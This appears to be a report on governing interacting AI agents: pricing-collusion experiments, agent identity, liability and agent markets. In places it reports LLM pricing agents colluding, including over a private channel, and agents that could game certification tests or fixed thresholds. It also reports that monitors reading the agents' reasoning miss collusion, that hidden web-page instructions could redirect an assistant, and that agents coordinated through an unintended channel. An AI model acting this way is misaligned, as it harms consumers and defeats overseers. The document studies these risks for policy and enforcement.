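*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a less successful attempt at enforcement. Agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 played a pricing game like the one with GPT-4, and another copy of the model acted as a "Warden" that could fine them.

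With two firms, the Warden lowered the average profit only from 0.44 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. With three firms, the average rose from 0.15 to 0.31, although the margins of error overlap.

This result fits the deterrence condition better than it first appears. Without the Warden, two colluding firms earned about 23% more than they would have by competing. The Warden's instructions were to fine the firms as little as possible, and its fines took only about 4% of their profits. Collusion was still profitable, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents ignore fines, but it does show the risk of letting another model set the size of a sanction.

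Garra tested a penalty that grows with the harm, an idea he took from Harrington's economic model of a cartel that faces some chance of detection. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel eventually charges, because firms that have decided to collude pay the same fine whether they overcharge by a little or a lot. Damages based on the overcharge rise with each price increase, so the cartel settles on a lower price.

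In Garra's version, a program kept a running total of each firm's overcharges. Each period, it multiplied this total by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The agents, running on DeepSeek-V3.1, saw only the reduced profit.

When the prompt encouraged high prices, the average price was 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that the market was monitored reduced this to 24%, and the hidden damages reduced it to 8%. The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so the agents seem to have responded to lower profits without knowing about any rule.

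Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random lowered prices even further, below the competitive level for that market. Garra points out that this intervention is harder to justify as regulation, because it puts a real competitor into the market. All these figures come from seven runs per condition with one model, and the ranking could change with more.

### Do written prohibitions always fail?

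Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents trying to maximise profit. Other experiments suggest that compliance depends on the model.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, an instruction to avoid collusion raised the small DeepSeek model's average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered profits, so both customers and firms were worse off. With GPT-5.4, the same instruction lowered the price from 1.55 to 1.47, almost exactly the competitive level. GPT-5 Mini agents in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game also responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, but the prohibition did not help with pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents in the Cournot market.

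This difference may arise because the prohibition is easier to follow in a pricing game, where an agent can comply by charging less. In the Cournot market, even a competitive firm makes more of the product that is cheaper for it to make, so an agent told not to specialise has to work out how much specialisation is too much. Under the constitution, each agent also had to maximise its own firm's profit, which gave it an incentive to break the prohibition.

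The wording of the goal can matter more than a warning. Garra, following Fish and colleagues, compared two prompts with the same goal of maximum long-run profit. One encouraged high prices, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually brings more sales. With the reminder, the average price was slightly below the competitive level before he added any regulation. Under the prompt that encouraged high prices, the warning about monitoring removed only part of the overcharge. Telling agents about a profitable way to comply may therefore work better than forbidding a profitable act.

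When agents have different owners, written rules are not enough, even if the model follows them perfectly. Each firm writes its own agent's prompt and profits if prices stay high. It can leave out the rule against collusion, choose a model that ignores it, or use wording that encourages high prices without mentioning collusion. Tennenholtz identified this problem in 1998. A written rule can be enough for a single owner that wants its agents to comply and uses a model that does, but among rivals somebody has to check whether each agent is following the rule.

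### What the enforcer has to see

An enforcer could read the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion, but this can fail even if the agents aren't hiding anything. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers adjusted the internal activity of the DeepSeek model to make it more or less collusive. Its profits ranged from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. A second model, which read DeepSeek's reasoning, put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Six other judge models tracked the change no better. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites a study by Lee and Park in which monitoring the reasoning also missed collusion.

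The Oracle avoids this problem by using only data on the firms' actions. It needs complete and accurate data on every firm's output, which the experiment supplied, and a competitive outcome to compare that data with. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could calculate this outcome because they had chosen the costs and the demand formula. A real regulator does not know exactly how demand responds to prices, and can easily mistake high costs for collusion or the reverse.

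Rules based on measurable signs also encourage agents to collude in ways the signs don't capture. Suppose both firms in the Cournot market cut their output of each product by 23% but keep the same product mix as under competition. The price rises from $63 to about $72, which is higher than if they had divided the market completely, and each firm earns about $1,588 instead of $1,444. The researchers would grade this run as tier 0, because production is no more specialised or concentrated than under competition.

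The Oracle might detect both firms cutting their output at the same moment, but they could do it gradually. Average profits fell by about 16% under the graph, which suggests that the agents did not switch to this strategy on a large scale, but fines account for some of that drop, so the evidence is not conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and they plan to test the graph for loopholes.

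One alternative is to test agents before they enter a market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to obtain a certificate showing that their agent prices competitively in simulated markets against a range of opponents. The tests would be secret and change often, and the certificate would lapse if the firm altered the agent's prompt. The argument for testing in advance is that competition law mostly punishes explicit agreements, and agents can keep prices high without leaving evidence of one.

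Certification would also catch agents that collude by default, before customers pay for them. But an agent might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. A certificate also covers only one agent at a time, while an agent's effect on prices can depend on the group it is in. Keppo and colleagues found that the same kind of agent can raise prices by 36% in one group and 3% in another. The simulated markets used for testing would therefore have to resemble the real one, including its number of sellers. Certification could reduce an enforcer's work but not replace the enforcer.

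### Beyond two firms

With only two firms, it is clear who is involved if one specialises in product A and the other in product B. In a market with a thousand sellers' agents, the Oracle would have to find out which of them were coordinating, and it would test so many combinations that some would look suspicious by chance. However, results from Keppo and colleagues suggest that collusion without direct messages becomes harder with more sellers, so there may be less of it to find.

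The effect of a sanction can also depend on the size of the market. Suspending one of two firms leaves the other with a monopoly until the suspension ends, while removing one of many sellers would do customers little harm. The Controller rarely suspended a firm, partly because it rejected 244 requests for suspension when the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough.

To suspend or fine a firm, the Controller must control both market access and the firm's profits. The experiment's software controlled both. A marketplace operator could too, but only for trade on its own site. A firm suspended there could move its agent to a competitor's site, or return under a new name if the operator does not know who owns the agent. Either would lower the expected penalty, so the fine would have to rise to compensate.

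The experiment also assumed an honest enforcer. The researchers wrote the graph, chose the thresholds and ran the Oracle, and they had no stake in the firms' profits. A marketplace operator that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, so it might set a lenient threshold. The public rulebook and the log would help outsiders notice if the operator broke the published rules, but not if those rules favoured the operator.

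The graph stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment tested enforcement but not meta-governance. Neither the agents nor their customers could challenge a finding or ask for a different threshold. If an operator revised the graph, anyone could compare the old and new versions line by line, but the graph contains no rule about who may revise it.

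## Who is responsible for what an agent does on someone's behalf?

The software that fined firms in the Cournot experiment could always identify each firm, which is not guaranteed in an open market. If a booking assistant can return under a new name that costs one cent, being excluded from the clinic's system costs its owner one cent, no matter how long an exclusion the clinic sets.

Reputation has the same weakness. An assistant with a bad record can start again as a newcomer, so the clinic has to treat every newcomer with suspicion, including the honest ones. Sanctions and reputation only work if an assistant loses something by abandoning its identity.

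With AI agents, it isn't even clear what the name should refer to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority someone has delegated to it. Excluding the model would shut out every patient who uses a popular product. Excluding the process or the configured agent would achieve little, because the process may end within seconds and an operator can change the agent's instructions or start a thousand copies. The delegated authority is the most useful target because it leads back to a person or company with money to lose.

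Many organisations cannot yet trace an action to the agent that took it. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. When agents share a key, the service that receives it cannot identify which one made the request.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an agent's action and a human principal "thin identity". "Thick identity" identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They imagine a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a home network. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The agents that examined the routers no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved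 the connection. With thin identity, the FBI would at least know whom to question.

### Binding an agent to a principal

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agents to supply this link, much as road safety relies on number plates and speed cameras as well as trained drivers.

Identity binding establishes who a principal is and connects that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the principal's name private and reveal it only for a legal claim, just as internet providers can reveal customers' details in a criminal investigation.

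A certificate records a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work. Someone has to issue the certificate, let others verify it and revoke it when the claim stops being true. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent. It can carry certificates and link the agent to its principal and to any sub-agents it creates. A registry would let a service look up an ID, although Chan and colleagues leave open whether one should exist. They also propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, and ways for people and agents to report incidents.

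Certificates can mislead if nobody checks the issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not examine them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Later proposals bind agents more tightly to those responsible for them. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Seán Boddy and colleagues want each agent to wear a "digital collar" listing its capabilities and identifying its responsible principal. The prototype in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses biometrics to verify the user and treats the agent's program code as part of its identity. A cryptographic proof then shows that this exact code carried out the recorded actions. The proof would expose an operator that replaced the code after certification, but an unaltered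 agent can still make mistakes.

### A booking for the wrong day

A traveller asks her AI assistant for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon on 5 June for no more than €200. The assistant writes the date as 05/06 in its message to a travel agency's agent. That agent reads the month first, books the room for 6 May and instructs a payment agent to pay the hotel €180. The traveller now has to find out where the mistake happened and get her money back.

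| Link | What to record | What the record helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | Her instruction in her own words, the spending limit and when the permission expires | Whether she asked for the wrong date |
| Assistant to travel agency's agent | The exact message, the permission passed on, and both agents' IDs and principals | Whether the assistant changed her instruction |
| Travel agency's agent to payment agent | The booking as the agent understood it, the payee, the amount and a reference to her permission | Whether the agency misread the message or exceeded the permission |
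| Payment agent to hotel | The receipt, booking number and cancellation terms | Who holds the money and how to recover it |

These records show that the traveller gave the right date and that its meaning changed between the assistant and the agency. Without the exact message, the assistant's developer and the agency could each blame the other. The agents must also be unable to edit the records, because they could otherwise hide their mistakes.

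Under a principle called scope attenuation, each delegation may narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it. If the traveller allows up to €200 for a room and the agency passes on permission to spend up to €180 at one hotel, the payment agent should refuse a charge of €300. It would still accept a €180 charge for the wrong date, because the amount is within the limit. If the request had included the traveller's original permission, and that permission had specified the month, the payment agent could have compared the dates and refused the charge. However, including it would also show her instructions to more companies.

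To undo the booking, the agency's agent first has to cancel it under the hotel's terms. Once the hotel confirms the cancellation, the payment agent can recover the €180, and each party records the refund so that nobody pays it twice. If the payment agent reversed the charge first, the hotel could still hold the room and demand payment.

Rolling back an agent's mistaken hotel booking after the cancellation deadline shifts the loss to the hotel, which may have turned other guests away. Compensation from whoever made the mistake may be fairer in that case. A rollback also cannot undo a physical injury. Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, since someone else would bear the loss. They suggest tying rollbacks to insurance, with a premium or a deductible.

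This chain is short enough for a person to check. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads a single task across thousands of sub-agents, making it hard for any human to reconstruct the decisions. An investigator would need records in a common format that software can search.

### What the standards cover

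Much of the work on agent identity builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use another service with a person's permission. Otsuka and colleagues judge that it handles a single delegation well. In an extension called on-behalf-of, the agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that names both of them, so that a service can tell them apart. Another extension sends a request for approval to the user's phone, even hours after the user gave the instruction, but people can't approve requests as fast as agents make them.

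The remaining links are harder. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a longer chain trace the authority back to the original person. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If the traveller permits "one refundable room" and the agency's agent presents a permission for "travel purchases", the payment agent cannot automatically detect that the second permission is broader than the first.

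| Standard or project | What it offers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Short-lived credentials that prove which running process is calling | In production use, but it does not cover permissions |
| AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force | Credentials that link an agent to its owner, built from existing standards | Early draft whose section on security was still blank in April |
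| TRAIL | Separate identifiers for organisations and their agents | Draft, with an application to a web standards registry pending |
| Singapore's guidance on securing agents | A registry of trusted agents, and a ban on passing on privileges without explicit permission | Published in October 2025 |
| US project on agent identity | Ten design principles, with worked examples to follow | Principles published in October |

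The US project belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked how companies might identify agents and what information an identity should contain. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The resulting principles give every agent an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. They also require temporary, revocable access and a log that the agent cannot alter.

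NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles. Even if it did, a valid identity would not guarantee that an agent's next action is acceptable. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the container, such as a certificate or a process, but not what the agent inside is about to do. For example, an attacker could redirect a correctly identified assistant just after it logs in by hiding instructions on a hotel's web page.

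### The costs of being identifiable

The records that would resolve the Lisbon dispute also show where the traveller planned to sleep and what she could afford. If her assistant used the same ID everywhere, the records could also reveal her doctor and her politics. Chan and colleagues warn that a leak could help attackers choose valuable targets, and that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowing.

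An intermediary that holds names in confidence reduces the exposure, but its database becomes a target. For simple checks, an agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the data behind it. A hotel could then confirm that a traveller will pay without learning who they are, although somebody would still need to be able to identify them in a dispute.

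A fixed certification fee costs small developers more per user. If certifying an agent costs €20,000, a company with a million users pays two cents per user, while one with a thousand pays €20. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of one set of identity proposals. If large services admit only agents that a few big companies vouch for, a small developer may not reach enough customers to cover its costs.

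Proportionate rules would ease both problems. An agent that reads public web pages could remain anonymous, while one that spends money would need a principal who can pay. Chan and colleagues accept that binding won't suit every use, and NIST expects organisations to apply its principles according to risk. Such rules would leave a gap for agents treated as low-risk, since large numbers of agents that only read pages can still overwhelm a site.

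### When does an agent's contract bind its principal?

The word "agent" causes confusion because lawyers already use it for someone who can act for another. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that an AI agent does not fit this definition because it isn't a legal person and so cannot consent, own property or bear responsibility.

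The traveller can still be bound by her assistant's booking. Nearly every US state has a law under which two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes the work of Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who call the AI "the means of attribution, not its target." They treat an AI system's legal status as a separate question from whose conduct its acts count as.

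The harder cases arise when an agent exceeds its instructions. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, notes that legal scholars have begun to apply the rules for human agents here:

- Actual authority covers what the principal permitted. A €180 room is within the traveller's limit, while a €900 suite is not.
- Apparent authority covers what the principal led the other side to believe. If she had told the hotel that her assistant could book anything, it might hold her to the suite.
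- Ratification occurs when the principal accepts the deal afterwards. If she knows the price and stays in the suite, she may have to pay for it.

A credential that states the €200 limit would prevent many of these disputes, because a hotel that had seen it could not reasonably believe the assistant was free to book the suite.

Contract law usually holds a party to what its words reasonably meant to the other side, even if it privately intended something else. The hotel received a clear request for 6 May from an agency it had reason to trust, so it has a good case for enforcing its terms. The traveller, the agency and the assistant's developer must then decide among themselves who bears the loss.

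### Dividing the blame for an injury

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses under negligence law, so an injury makes a better example. Suppose the traveller has a bad knee and asks for a room she can reach without stairs. Her request is lost somewhere in the chain, and she falls on the stairs to a third-floor room, suffering €10,000 of harm.

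The assistant's developer may have been careless if it knew that its product dropped conditions when summarising requests. The agency may have been careless if its agent never repeated the request for confirmation. The traveller may share the blame if she ignored a confirmation that mentioned the third floor and the stairs. If a court set their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, the developer would pay €5,000, the agency would pay €3,000, and the traveller would bear the remaining €2,000 of the loss.

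Srinivasan argues that existing rules fit such chains badly. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but here no human chose the combination of agents that did the job. The doctrine on when a component's maker is liable for the finished product assumes that someone selected the components in advance, whereas the assistant chose the agency's agent while running. A court could also hold several companies jointly responsible, but to divide the loss it would need to know what each agent contributed.

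Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. The law's wording seems to cover all three, which helps the traveller. But she would still have to prove that a company was negligent and that its negligence contributed to her fall.

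Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require traceable records before serious harm occurs. The requirement would work better with a penalty for missing records. For example, a court could presume that a company without records dropped the condition, which would give companies a reason to keep them.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Identifying every principal helps less in competition law. American and European law prohibit competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but generally let each firm consider its rivals' prices when setting its own. Pricing agents that keep prices high without exchanging messages can therefore fall outside this prohibition.

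Suppose two hotels in Lisbon charge €100 a night. Each hotel's agent finds that the other matches any discount within an hour, so discounts bring in no extra guests. Both agents stop offering them, and prices gradually rise to €130. Guests pay what they would under a cartel, but an investigator finds no promise or message between the hotels. Treating matching prices as proof of an agreement would also punish hotels that raised prices because their costs had gone up. If both hotels bought their agent from the same vendor, the investigator can look for evidence there, but using the same product is not in itself an agreement.

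In other cases, the law may be too harsh. A columnist in Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok*, who had warned nine years earlier that the law could not deal with colluding algorithms, now worries that legal doctrine "may reach too far". For example, the agents in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices over a private channel. If the law attributes an agent's acts to its principal, a hotel owner who only asked for higher profits could become part of a cartel without knowing it.

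Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. No court has to use these factors, and they do not settle whether a hotel owner who did not know what her agent was doing should be punished as a conspirator. A court could instead order her to stop using the agent and repay the extra profit.

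The column's headline calls for records of who deployed which agents. Records of the instructions agents were given would also help, because they could show whether an owner encouraged high prices. But if the law requires an agreement and there was none, even perfect records will not prove an offence.

### Could the population itself be responsible?

In the Lisbon mix-up, the assistant wrote the date in the usual European order, and the agency's agent read it in the usual American order. Even with a complete log, a court could decide that neither company was careless. It could decide the same about the clinic, where each assistant sent only one request a second.

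The philosopher Christian List says there is a responsibility gap when harm has occurred but nobody can trace it to a person who should answer for it. In *Q&A*, an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), he asks whether society should treat such harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to close the gap. Corporate law offers a precedent, because a company can owe compensation even if none of its employees or managers is individually liable.

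This works for companies because they are group agents. According to List, any agent must represent its environment in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a square can form patterns that no individual intended, but it has no goals as a crowd.

The clinic's thousand assistants are a crowd in this sense, because they each have a goal but share no common one. OpenAI's agents came closer to being a single agent in July 2026, when they divided up work toward a common aim. But they also got in one another's way, so it is debatable whether they formed one agent or hundreds with similar aims.

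Either way, a claim against the swarm would have been pointless. The law can sanction a company by taking its assets, but List asks how anyone would sanction a group of AI systems. The swarm had no property, and OpenAI could end it at any time, so a victim seeking compensation would have had to sue OpenAI.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, to give groups of agents something to lose. It could hold property and make contracts, and victims could sue it. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to the company, which would provide thin identity by linking the act to the human owners.

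Thick identity would emerge from the company's need for money and computing power. The agents running the company would lose resources if it had to pay damages, so they would share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs. Companies that shared control with the wrong agents would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because even careful owners cannot predict or watch everything their agents do. For the same reason, the law punishes violent employees as well as negligent employers.

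The argument depends on the managing agents caring about the company's future, which an agent created for a single task may not do. The evidence from the Cournot market is mixed, since fines improved the average agent's conduct but some firms kept colluding and paying the fines. An A-corp with €1,000 in the bank couldn't compensate the traveller for a €10,000 injury. Its owners would be liable only if they could reasonably have prevented the injury, so the structure could protect them at the traveller's expense.

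To address the shortage of money, Boddy and colleagues propose requiring agents with no identifiable principal to incorporate and hold assets or insurance before they can use the open network. The researchers expect some agents to do this voluntarily, but only because the network would otherwise exclude them. Someone would therefore have to control access, which is difficult when agents can run on private computers and imitate human users.

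Other scholars want responsibility to stay with existing persons and companies. In Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personality for AI systems, though they also reject treating them as mere tools. When a population of agents has one owner, keeping responsibility with that owner is simpler, since the owner can pay and change how the agents work.

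When agents have many owners, the law could close some gaps by assigning losses in advance to whoever can best prevent them. In the Lisbon case, the law could make the travel agency pay whether or not it was careless, because the agency deals with many assistants and can insist on an unambiguous date format. The agency would probably spread the cost among its customers by raising prices slightly. When agents deal with one another without a company in between, victims would bear such losses themselves unless the agents' owners had to pay into a common insurance fund.

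## Can markets share out resources fairly among agents?

Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong, but not which 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients get an appointment. MCP and A2A don't determine that either, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds the same gap in newer standards. x402 lets an agent pay, and ERC-8004 lets it show its identity and past behavior, but neither decides who gets a resource when many agents request it. Economists often use markets to decide this.

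### What a price can do

Suppose two travellers' assistants both want the last room by the beach, and the only other room is in town. The beach room is worth 30 credits more than the town room to the first traveller, and 80 more to the second. If the second assistant pays the first assistant 50 credits to take the town room, both travellers gain. The first is 20 credits better off than with the beach room, and the second is 30 better off than with the town room.

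*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, in which two assistants' users want the same beach. The assistant that gives way can spend its credits later on something its user cares about more. Neither assistant needs to know why the other's user wants the beach. A central planner would have to collect and compare everyone's preferences, which the researchers think would overwhelm any single coordinator once there are enough agents. In a market, each agent only has to compare the price with what its own user would give up.

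Payments can also pass along a delegation chain. An agent that sells a financial report for ten credits might pay three to the agent that found the data, which rewards the second agent for getting better at finding data.

This argument holds only if sellers compete, and pricing agents can undermine competition without any agreement between them. It also assumes that what people will pay shows how much they want something, but what they will pay also depends on how much money they have.

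### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy can be intentional or accidental. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other.

A company that builds a closed market to test its purchasing agents has created an intentional, almost impermeable sandbox. If millions of assistants start paying one another in euros, the result is accidental and fully permeable, no different from agents joining the existing economy. The researchers expect this second outcome unless somebody acts to prevent it.

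They worry that a crash among fast-moving agents could spread to people's savings. One remedy they propose is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. For example, if a household could convert at most €100 into agent credits, even a total collapse would directly cost it no more than that. But the limit would also restrict what the household's assistant could buy. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, because its value comes from affecting the world outside.

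No single company controls how permeable the whole economy is, and a platform that restricts its agents to credits may lose customers to one that lets its agents accept euros.

### Equal budgets and shared goals

People would enter an agent market with unequal wealth. To offset this, Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data.

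On Dworkin's account, the result is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. Fast computing tonight costs 70, and slow computing tomorrow costs 10. Ana has a deadline, so she buys the fast slot and keeps 30 credits. Ben buys the slow slot and keeps 90. Each could have made the other's choice, so neither has reason to envy the other. If Ben had started with only 20 credits, he could not have afforded the fast slot and might well envy Ana.

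Equal budgets encourage fraud, because someone who registers as ten people gets 1,000 credits instead of 100. The researchers suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, either by having other verified people vouch for them or by scanning their iris. Both methods add to the loss of privacy from identification.

A market can also serve a collective goal, in what the paper calls a mission economy. A university that wanted to reduce its peak electricity use could pay credits to agents that charge its vehicles at night. But an agent might charge more vehicles than necessary at peak times so that it could later collect credits for stopping. Critics of mission-led policy also say that governments oversimplify the goal, favour particular firms, or help one cause at the expense of another. Tomašev and colleagues concede that such policies have yet to succeed in many areas.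 They report no experiments on their proposed markets, and recommend starting with small pilots in places such as a campus energy grid or the water supply of a farming district.

### Could general intelligence first appear in a network?

In December 2025, several of the same researchers gave markets a larger role in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI would be a single system, which its developer could test before release. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may instead first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

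For example, four agents could produce a financial report together. One finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code and a fourth assembles the report. The group can do something that none of its members can do alone. A network that could do this for enough kinds of task would be generally capable, even though nobody had built or tested it as a whole.

The argument is partly economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models and pay for systems that send each task to the right one. Common protocols make specialized models easier to combine.

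The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Specialised agents on a shared forum found more security flaws in Anthropic's test, but the large groups in Silo-Bench could not combine what they knew to solve the hardest problems. The paper also relies on the limits of single agents, reporting that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By May 2026, METR put one model's limit at 16 hours or more, which makes it more likely that a single system will get there before a group of agents does.

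The market rules the researchers propose would be useful either way. These form the first of four layers of defence, followed by safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. Several of the rules work by changing what an action costs:

- A tax on harm to others. An agent that fills a shared database with text 95% the same as existing entries makes everyone's searches worse, so it would pay a high fee to add it.
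- A tiny charge on each interaction. At 0.1 cents per request, a booking assistant that asks every second would pay €3.60 an hour, and one that asks every minute would pay 6 cents.
- A bond. An agent deposits money before a risky task and loses it if an independent overseer finds misconduct.
- Safety certificates. Safe agents may cost more to run, so they will lose business unless buyers can recognise them and will pay extra.

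The charge per request would cut the clinic's 54,000 useless requests a minute, but it would hardly affect who gets an appointment, because the race lasts about two seconds and two requests cost 0.2 cents. A bond shuts out honest operators who cannot spare the money.

The researchers argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can see and slow the dealings between agents. Overseers can do this only when the dealings go through the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves through a software service that nobody had intended as a channel.

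### Four ways to share out 100 appointments

The clinic can use several rules to choose among its 1,000 patients. Suppose 60 need urgent care and 200 are well off, with 12 patients in both groups. A well-off patient would pay €200 for an urgent appointment and €100 for a routine one, while the others would pay €80 and €20 respectively.

Under first come, first served, well-off patients pay for assistants that request appointments ten times a second instead of once. In both auctions, each assistant submits one sealed bid, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. In the token auction, each patient has 100 tokens a year for all medical bookings and bids 60 for an urgent appointment or 10 for a routine one. Ties are broken at random.

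| Rule | Requests | Urgent patients who get a slot (of 60) | Slots that go to the 200 well-off patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 2,800 a second at opening | About 6 | About 68 |
| Money auction | 1,000 in total | 12 | 100 |
| Equal-token auction | 1,000 in total | 60 | About 20 |
| Lottery | 1,000 in total | About 6 | About 20 |

First come, first served does worst on request load and no better than chance on urgency. It also attracts resellers, as Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) describe in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*. Scalpers use software to book free slots under false names. When they find a buyer, they cancel the booking and instantly rebook the slot in the buyer's name. In China, scalpers have sold appointments at prestigious hospitals for up to 50 times the official price.

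Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting applications for a day and then drawing lots. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw, so a scalper cannot pass it to a customer. This works only if bookings are tied to a person's identity, because otherwise a scalper could enter the draw under many false names and sell the winning slots. In laboratory experiments with people, scalpers made steady profits under first come, first served when demand was high. Under the lottery they made none, and fewer than 20% were still trying by the final round.

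A lottery also gives booking assistants no reason to race or to ask twice. But it ignores medical need, so about 54 of the 60 urgent patients would miss out.

The money auction serves 12 of the 60 urgent patients, twice as many as the lottery, but only because those 12 are rich. The other 48 lose to well-off patients with routine complaints. The auction would also raise €10,000, a serious point in its favour. If an appointment costs the clinic €100 to provide, the money would pay for 100 more.

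Economists call the value lost by insisting on a fair allocation the "price of fairness". Measured by what patients would pay, the appointments are worth €11,200 under the money auction and about €7,680 under the token auction, so the price of fairness seems to be about €3,500. But that figure largely reflects differences in wealth rather than need, because a rich patient would pay more for a routine check-up than a poor patient would for an urgent appointment.

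Tokens give the best result in the table, but this depends on what else patients can spend them on. If tokens were good only for this one morning's appointments, patients would have no reason to save them. Everyone would bid all 100, and the auction would become a lottery. If the tokens have to last all year, patients with chronic illnesses run out first. If an appointment usually costs 30 tokens, a patient who needs ten appointments a year can buy only three, so equal budgets penalise the people who most need care. The clinic could give these patients more tokens, but a doctor would have to decide who qualifies.

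It could also drop the bidding, give the 60 urgent patients their slots and draw lots for the other 40. That matches the token auction's result without asking patients to decide what a slot is worth to them. But assistants would soon learn to call every request urgent. Tokens discourage this because a false claim uses up part of the patient's budget. Without tokens, staff would have to check the claims, and 1,000 claims at two minutes each would take 33 hours. A quicker method is to have doctors note which of the 100 patients they see anyway made false claims, and move those patients' later requests down the list.

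### Project Deal

The token auction assumes that every assistant bids equally well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test of what happens when agents differ. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and a week to bargain in the company's chat system, without a human approving any deal.

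Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know about the difference. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and in that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Anthropic found that, for items that sold in more than one run, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12, and at about five deals per person they add up to roughly $14 on a $100 budget. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

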